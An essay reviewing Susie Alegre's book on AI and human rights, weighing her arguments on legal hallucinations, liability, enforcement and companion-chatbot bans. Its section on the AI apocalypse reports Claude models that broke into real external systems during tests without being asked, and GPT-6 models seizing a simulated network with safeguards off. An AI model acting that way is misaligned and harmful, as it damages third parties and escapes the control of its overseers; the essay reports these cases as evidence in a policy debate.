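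Lawyers have made similar mistakes with chatbots. In a 2023 case against the airline Avianca, lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Alegre told Humanism Now that when the court questioned the lawyers in the case her book describes, they went back to ChatGPT, asked whether a case was real and filed the invented excerpt it gave them. The court fined them. It was clear who was responsible, because lawyers are accountable for what they file.

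In a passage on Goodreads, Alegre puts the error rate of AI tools on legal questions at 69 to 88 per cent. The figure comes from research described in Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 200,000 questions each about US federal court cases. Some questions were simple, such as who wrote an opinion, while others asked whether two cases were in tension. Llama 2 did worst, at 88 per cent. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of the study, added GPT-4, which was wrong 58 per cent of the time.

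Alegre quoted the original range correctly, but that range comes from 2023 models answering from memory. Her comparison with a human lawyer is also unfair, since a lawyer asked about a random federal case would look it up. On Humanism Now, she wrongly recalled the research as a test of AI trained specifically on federal cases.

Newer systems have done much better. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT and three legal AI products with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. The AI products averaged 80 per cent for accuracy and the lawyers 71 per cent. The lawyers used traditional research methods, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The best models now rarely invent statutes, even without looking them up. *NitiBench+* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra made up 0.2 per cent of the sections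 of Thai law they cited.

Court decisions seem to be harder for language models to cite correctly than laws. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9 per cent of the models' references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8 per cent of their references to laws. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in false citations across eight generations of ChatGPT.

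Measurements of how often AI invents court cases can be unreliable, because real cases look fake if they are missing from the registry used to check them. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written texts against two versions of a national court registry, built ten weeks apart. The apparent rate of invented cases was 15 to 21 per cent with one version and 0.1 to 1.1 per cent with the other.

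False citations are reaching the courts more often. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of court cases in which AI hallucinations have turned up. Of its 2,203 entries, 1,264 date from 2026, and some concern judges' own orders. Greater use of AI explains at least part of the increase. According to Stanford HAI, more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026 show signs of AI use.

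But people have less reason to check a tool that is usually right. Alegre calls this automation complacency and says the danger comes from how people perceive the technology, an explanation that has held up better than the error rate she gives.

Greater accuracy does not settle whether AI should replace judges. Alegre accepts some automation in certain disputes and software that sifts documents, but she thinks judging takes a mixture of intellect and feeling that AI lacks. Her principle of responsibility gives her a stronger argument. Judges give reasons under their own names, and a higher court can overturn their decisions. Someone who loses a case decided by a machine also needs a person to complain to. This is a good argument for a right of appeal to a human judge, but it does not rule out letting AI decide small claims first.

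### Moderators, minerals and water

Alegre also holds companies responsible for harm done before a product reaches its users. The New Statesman describes badly paid workers in Kenya, Uganda and India who sifted descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that ChatGPT could learn to recognise them. Alegre calls this the "exporting of trauma" and notes that Meta paid $52 million to settle a claim by content moderators in the United States. Those moderators reviewed Facebook posts, so the settlement is evidence about the injury from reviewing such material, not about AI training in particular.

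Companies often employ such workers through contractors, which makes the companies harder to hold responsible. In 2024, however, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed moderators hired by a contractor to sue Meta in Kenya, as Alegre's principle requires.

Responsibility is harder to trace for minerals. House of Ethics quotes the book's claim that any mineral in our technology is "likely bound up in environmental degradation and human rights abuses". In the United States, former child cobalt miners from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and their families sued Apple, Microsoft, Tesla and other companies, and lost on appeal in March 2024. The judges held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the people who forced children to work.

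The harm from energy use is spread even more widely. Alegre calls it a "fallacy" that virtual worlds are greener, and says the information and communications sector produced more emissions than aviation fuel even before the AI boom. That figure covers phones, networks and data centres together, so we can't use it to work out how much AI adds.

A state may still have to answer for harm this widespread. In April 2024 the Strasbourg court held in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* that Switzerland had violated Article 8 by doing too little about climate change. An association of older women won the case, but the court rejected the claims of individual members because climate change had not affected them severely enough. The ruling concerns a country's total emissions, so villagers whose wells run dry because of a data centre would probably do better with local planning or water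 law.

### Criminal liability for makers

Alegre wants the people who develop, sell and deploy AI to be liable for deaths like those that occurred or were threatened in her chatbot cases. Criminal liability in particular, she told Policy Prompt, "really focuses the mind". A company can budget for damages and insure against them, but insurance cannot keep a director out of prison. Directors who risk prison therefore have a strong reason to ask, before launch, how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

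Samson, the podcast's co-host, objected that makers of guns and cluster bombs have rarely been held responsible for what other people did with those weapons. Alegre largely agreed, and said it depends on the country and the details. She could have added that a gun maker loses control of a gun once it sells it, whereas a chatbot company runs its product throughout every conversation.

The main obstacle to prosecution is that serious crimes usually require a guilty mind. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England, but only for someone who intends to encourage it, and a chatbot company is unlikely to have intended that. A prosecutor would need some other offence, perhaps one modelled on workplace safety law, under which a British employer can commit a crime by exposing the public to a risk without meaning any harm. Human rights law does not clearly require governments to create such an offence.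 In the stray dogs case, the Strasbourg court said that civil or disciplinary remedies may be enough when nobody caused the harm intentionally.

Recent lawsuits suggest that civil liability can lead companies to change their products even without criminal prosecution. In October 2024, Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, the maker of his chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. That autumn the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle her case and several others. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

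The timing fits Alegre's claim that liability changes design but does not prove it, since regulators, politicians and journalists were also pressing both companies. The settlements did not determine whether Character.AI was legally responsible for any of the deaths. Both changes protect children, but the Belgian man and the Windsor intruder were adults. The threat of prison might persuade companies to do more for adults, but it might also make them so cautious that their chatbots end the conversation whenever a user mentions despair, including users who have nobody else to tell.

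## Enforcing existing law, and how reviewers judged the book

Alegre's remedy for most of these harms is to enforce laws that already exist. A Goodreads reader quotes the book on this point: "What is missing is not the law; in many cases it is enforcement". According to the New Statesman, she names privacy, anti-discrimination, labour, environmental, intellectual property and criminal law, and the human rights law that underpins them. She argues that governments should apply these laws to AI and "identify specific gaps that need to be filled".

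On The Evolving Leader, Alegre used the word "exceptionalism" for the idea that anything goes with technology because existing laws weren't written with it in mind. Judges regularly apply old laws to new situations, and she sees no reason why AI should be different.

Italy shows that this can work. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a popular companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, though it took until 2025 to fine the company €5 million. Ordinary data protection law already required a legal basis for using the data, so the authority did not need a law about AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used its consumer protection powers to make companies delete algorithms built on unlawfully obtained data. Vass Bednar, co-host of Policy Prompt, wondered whether this remedy works, since no individual has to answer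 for what happened. Deletion also does little about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Individuals who want to sue have a harder time. In The Breaker's *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation*, Alegre says the real gap is access to justice, because a person's chance of bringing a case depends on where they live, what it costs and how much they can afford to lose. Companies can make this worse. The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* found that the terms of several companion apps said their services were governed by laws from outside the UK and EU, and gave no information about the local representative the companies must have.

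Enforcement and new law are harder to separate than Alegre suggests. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, tried to sue Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing it had secretly tracked. The UK Supreme Court stopped the claim in 2021 because he had not shown what damage each user had suffered. Few people would sue alone over a small loss, so Parliament would have to change the law before users could enforce their rights together. At the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a stream of suicide and self-harm material online, the coroner already had the power to question executives from Meta and Pinterest. But as the New Statesman notes, the case also helped to bring about a new law, the Online Safety Act 2023.

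### Who should do the enforcing

Alegre made her most specific proposal after the book, when she told Humanism Now that Britain should give its Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) more power and, above all, more money to take on cases about AI. She prefers this to creating a new body staffed by people who are "all very excited about AI" but have no experience of inequality or human rights abuses. She also thinks Britain approaches AI too much through its data protection and communications regulators.

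The EHRC needs the money. Its budget fell from about £70 million when it opened in 2007 to about £17 million by the early 2020s. It has also shown that it can help workers challenge the use of AI. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app after its facial recognition checks failed to match his selfies to his profile picture. The EHRC and a trade union helped to fund his discrimination claim, which few couriers could have paid for themselves, and Uber settled it in 2024.

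However, the EHRC would be less useful against the products that worry Alegre most. Its strongest powers concern discrimination, and making every user equally dependent on a chatbot is not discrimination. The EHRC could not use the Human Rights Act directly against most companies that make companion chatbots, and a case against the government for failing to protect people from them would be slow and uncertain. Britain would therefore still need its data protection and communications regulators.

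Alegre's emphasis on money also explains her caution about the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. On Humanism Now, she said its effect in practice was "anybody's guess". The Act requires companies to assess risks to human rights, and she doubts that people who know little about human rights can do this well. She also said "nothing's going to change" if governments do not fund the regulator.

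### A global regulator or a narrow ban

Alegre is more critical of calls for a world AI regulator. The book dismisses "grandiose new global regulators", and on Pondering AI she called the argument for an international body and convention "obfuscation". In her view, the argument implies that no law applies to AI now and gives governments an excuse to do nothing until they have agreed on everything. She also doubts that countries could enforce such an agreement when international institutions are already under strain. She particularly objects to putting people who build and sell AI in charge.

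Alegre prefers narrow laws against known harms. Her example is sexual deepfakes, where existing criminal law may be unclear and a legislature can create an offence.

Two events in late 2026 help test this preference. On 2 December, an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of people into fake nudes, began to apply (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

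So far the comparison favours Alegre, because the EU has a ban in force while the UN has only a request and a deadline. The same EU amendment that added this narrow ban also postponed the AI Act's broader duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

But the nudification ban is part of the AI Act, so the EU did not have to set up a new system of regulators and fines. Narrow bans are much easier to pass once a broad law exists. They also don't apply abroad, which is a problem if an app's maker is there. Alegre herself wants an international ban on autonomous weapons, so she can't object to every new treaty about AI. According to an April 2026 Goodreads review, the book ends by pointing to new legal frameworks, including the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy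 and the rule of law. Under that convention, states are supposed to apply their human rights obligations to AI, and there is no new global regulator, so it fits her position better than it first appears to.

### Banning artificial friends

In December 2024 Alegre proposed a much bigger ban, writing that countries could forbid the sale of AI "designed to replace human emotional relationships" and heavily penalise companies that try to get round it. A boy at an event had asked her why we don't just ban AI girlfriends, and she thought it a good question. Her precedent is subliminal advertising, which European legislators banned because it might manipulate people, without waiting for proof that it worked.

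A ban on selling AI companions only partly fits Alegre's claim that existing law mostly suffices. She says European data protection law and the AI Act may already make some companion products unlawful, but that finding out will take years of expensive litigation. A ban would settle the question sooner. This argument is reasonable for products that manipulate their users or are aimed at children. It is weaker for an adult who knows what a chatbot is and likes talking to it, because selling that adult a companion is mostly legal now, so a ban would be a large new restriction rather than a way to fill a gap in the law. A court might also have to decide whether the ban interfered disproportionately with the user's private life.

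Goutbeek (2026), an AI fellow at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, also argues that current EU rules on AI companions are insufficient and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law.

Deciding what to ban is harder. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy. The documented emotional harms generally involved people who wanted intimacy or mental health support, and people seek these from general chatbots too. Pierre, the Belgian man whose death prompted the book, may have done so. A ban on only products marketed as companions would miss cases like his, but a ban on any chatbot that someone might befriend would cover ChatGPT. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the American technology policy think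 tank ITIF, makes a similar complaint about bans for children. It adds that such bans stop young people from using chatbots for good purposes and force companies to check users' ages, and it favors better parental controls instead.

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) supports strong restrictions but describes them as product recalls. A company would have to withdraw its bot and show it was safe before selling it again. Brookings counts damage to children's social development and adults' social skills among the harms, alongside missing guardrails and manipulative design, so teaching a bot to discourage suicide would not be enough. This is more practical than Alegre's ban because it puts the burden of proof on the company. It would not fully satisfy her, since a recalled product can return to the market and she objects to artificial friends even when they are safe.

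American states have been more cautious. Public Citizen's state bill tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists a 2026 New York law banning AI companions for minors on social media and a Nebraska law protecting minors from extreme harms. Bills in Missouri and New Mexico failed. Alegre told Pondering AI that a ban for under-18s was one option, and legislators seem most willing to accept that one.

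### The AI apocalypse

Alegre thinks warnings of an AI catastrophe draw attention away from what AI is already doing. In a passage that Bednar read out on Policy Prompt, Alegre writes that the problem in 2023 was people's thoughtless adoption of AI "over art and humanity", not the future apocalypse described by the "so-called Godfathers of AI and their doom-monger friends". The godfathers are pioneers of modern AI, two of whom, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have warned that it could escape human control.

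Paul Samson, the other host, objected that such labels lump different things together. He distinguished a superintelligent AI that turns against human interests from an AI so good at surveillance that people lose their autonomy. He added that AI companies hold very different positions, as do the godfathers of AI. Alegre replied that talk of AI as a magical new force makes it seem inevitable, and called this "a bit of a sleight of hand". She said that while people worry about the future, companies can put AI into everything without anyone looking closely at the results. Samson said he felt overwhelmed by many distractions and did not think there was a single big one.

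Alegre may be right that companies benefit from this talk, but they could benefit whether or not the danger is real. Some evidence also suggests that the talk doesn't distract the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Politicians have limited time, however, and may respond differently from survey participants.

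The best reply to Alegre is that loss of control is no longer only a prediction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real external systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued, though nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

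These incidents were small. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. Capabilities are growing fast. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the institute had switched off their safeguards and the network had no active defenders. In April, the best model had only just beaten a small, weakly defended network.

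Alegre's own principles support acting on this. She says states must protect people from dangers to life they know about, and she praises legislators for banning subliminal advertising before anyone had proved it worked. It would be odd to demand more proof about a danger that could kill far more people. She could fairly reply that Anthropic's staff made the mistake and Anthropic should answer for it, which is what she says about every other AI harm. People who fear loss of control would mostly agree, but would add that liability after a catastrophe is of little use.

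### The reviews

Most reviewers liked the book. Marina Wheeler, a barrister herself, called it "eye-opening" in the New Statesman and disputed almost nothing in it. House of Ethics praised it even more warmly, finding it original because it analyses what technologies do to people rather than the technologies themselves. The review thought the book's great merit was that it made human rights understandable to everyone.

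Ramet (2025) reviewed the book for the academic journal *Human Rights Review* under the title *Susie Alegre, Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*. The publisher's online summary of the two-page review is not a reliable guide to Ramet's opinion, because it calls the book an article and describes killer robots as persuading users to commit crimes. Ahmed Qasem Hussein, reviewing the book in Arabic for the journal *Istishraf*, called it a distinctive contribution that combines law with philosophical reflection.

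The Freethinker was the most critical. It agreed with Alegre that companies use AI to discipline workers and increase profits, but thought she blamed the technology for the faults of the society that uses it. It called her position "neo-Luddism" and wanted to transform that society.

On Goodreads, 71 per cent of the book's 117 ratings are four or five stars. Readers who are new to the subject tend to praise its clarity, while those who have studied the subject often find the book superficial. One reader complains that some references are only web addresses and that Alegre sometimes says what caused an event without giving evidence.

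### Is it one-sided?

The Freethinker and a Goodreads reviewer who has taught AI ethics call the book "incredibly biased against technological development". The Freethinker also objects to exaggeration, such as the claim that using ChatGPT to help write a eulogy shows AI being "deployed to exploit death".

Alegre's answer, given on Humanism Now and The Evolving Leader, is that she is "not selling AI" and that plenty of other people will explain its benefits. She also says that AI is not one thing. In her view, predicting how proteins fold may transform medicine, but that doesn't make a chatbot doctor a good idea, just as the value of gold is no argument for radioactive substances.

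This answer works only when the benefits and harms come from different products, but the same AI companion can comfort some users and isolate others. Her protein example is also out of date. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job that specialised systems usually do. The same kind of model is now used for both chat and biology. A barrister may leave the benefits for the other side to argue, but judges deciding on proportionality have to consider them, and so does a reader who wants to know whether to ban something.

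### Is it thin on solutions?

Ilaria Fevola, a fellow human rights lawyer, wrote on Goodreads that the book should have explained how people can claim their rights, what companies should do and how legislators should respond. Several other readers agreed. One reader defended Alegre, saying the book was meant as a warning, not a plan.

Hussein does report some concrete demands in the book, including independent checks on AI systems, more transparency about algorithms and a way to challenge decisions that affect people's lives. But these are familiar proposals, and Alegre's more distinctive ones, funding the EHRC and banning companion AI, came in later interviews and articles. Fevola's complaint about the book is therefore mostly fair. If the problem is a lack of enforcement, readers need to know who should enforce which law and who will pay for it.

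### Does it treat people as helpless?

According to The Freethinker, the book has a "very diminished notion of human agency", in which institutions such as the European Court of Human Rights impose rules from above to protect helpless people from machines. A Goodreads reader who prefers protest to litigation wrote that Alegre's approach depends on political and legal systems being reasonably democratic, which the reader thinks they are not.

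Alegre argues that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, were protesting against "unethical entrepreneurs" who used machines to push down wages and sell inferior goods, rather than resisting innovation. They lost, she writes, "not because they were wrong, but because they were crushed". She clearly admires people who acted for themselves, and House of Ethics quotes her as insisting that "we have the power to choose".

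On the podcast The Evolving Leader, Alegre suggested that individuals refuse products, ask what they are for, and let someone else be the first to buy them. She admitted that this takes courage at work, and said people had told her that questioning AI there is professional death.

Human rights cases also start with ordinary people. Georgeta Stoicescu, a pensioner, took Romania to court over its stray dogs, and the judges in Strasbourg depend on people like her to bring cases. So The Freethinker is wrong to see only helpless people in the book. But the Luddites are an awkward example for a lawyer, because Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence in 1812 and that law helped crush them. Hollywood's screenwriters, another of Alegre's examples, won their limits on AI by striking. The best defence of her approach is that human rights law protects people who organise, since both the UDHR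 and the ECHR include the right to join a trade union.

### Can it rely on a weakening international order?

An April 2026 Goodreads reviewer could not read the book without thinking of the power of technology companies and the erosion of international law. Interviewers had raised the same issues with Alegre in 2024. She agreed that the international order was under perhaps its greatest threat in 75 years, but pointed to the national and regional laws that courts still apply every day. In September 2024 she saw "renewed hope" for human rights law in Britain, and added that people have to be optimists to become human rights lawyers.

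This is a good reply as long as the national laws survive. A British court can apply the Human Rights Act whatever happens at the UN. But in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to leave the ECHR and repeal the Act, and Reform UK also wants to leave. That month Alegre still stressed the Act's importance in the IBA's *AI, ethics and human rights* (2025). If Parliament repealed it, people in Britain would keep their privacy, equality and consumer laws but lose much of the human rights law that she relies on to connect them. Most of the largest AI companies are in the United States, which has never been subject to the European Court of Human Rights.
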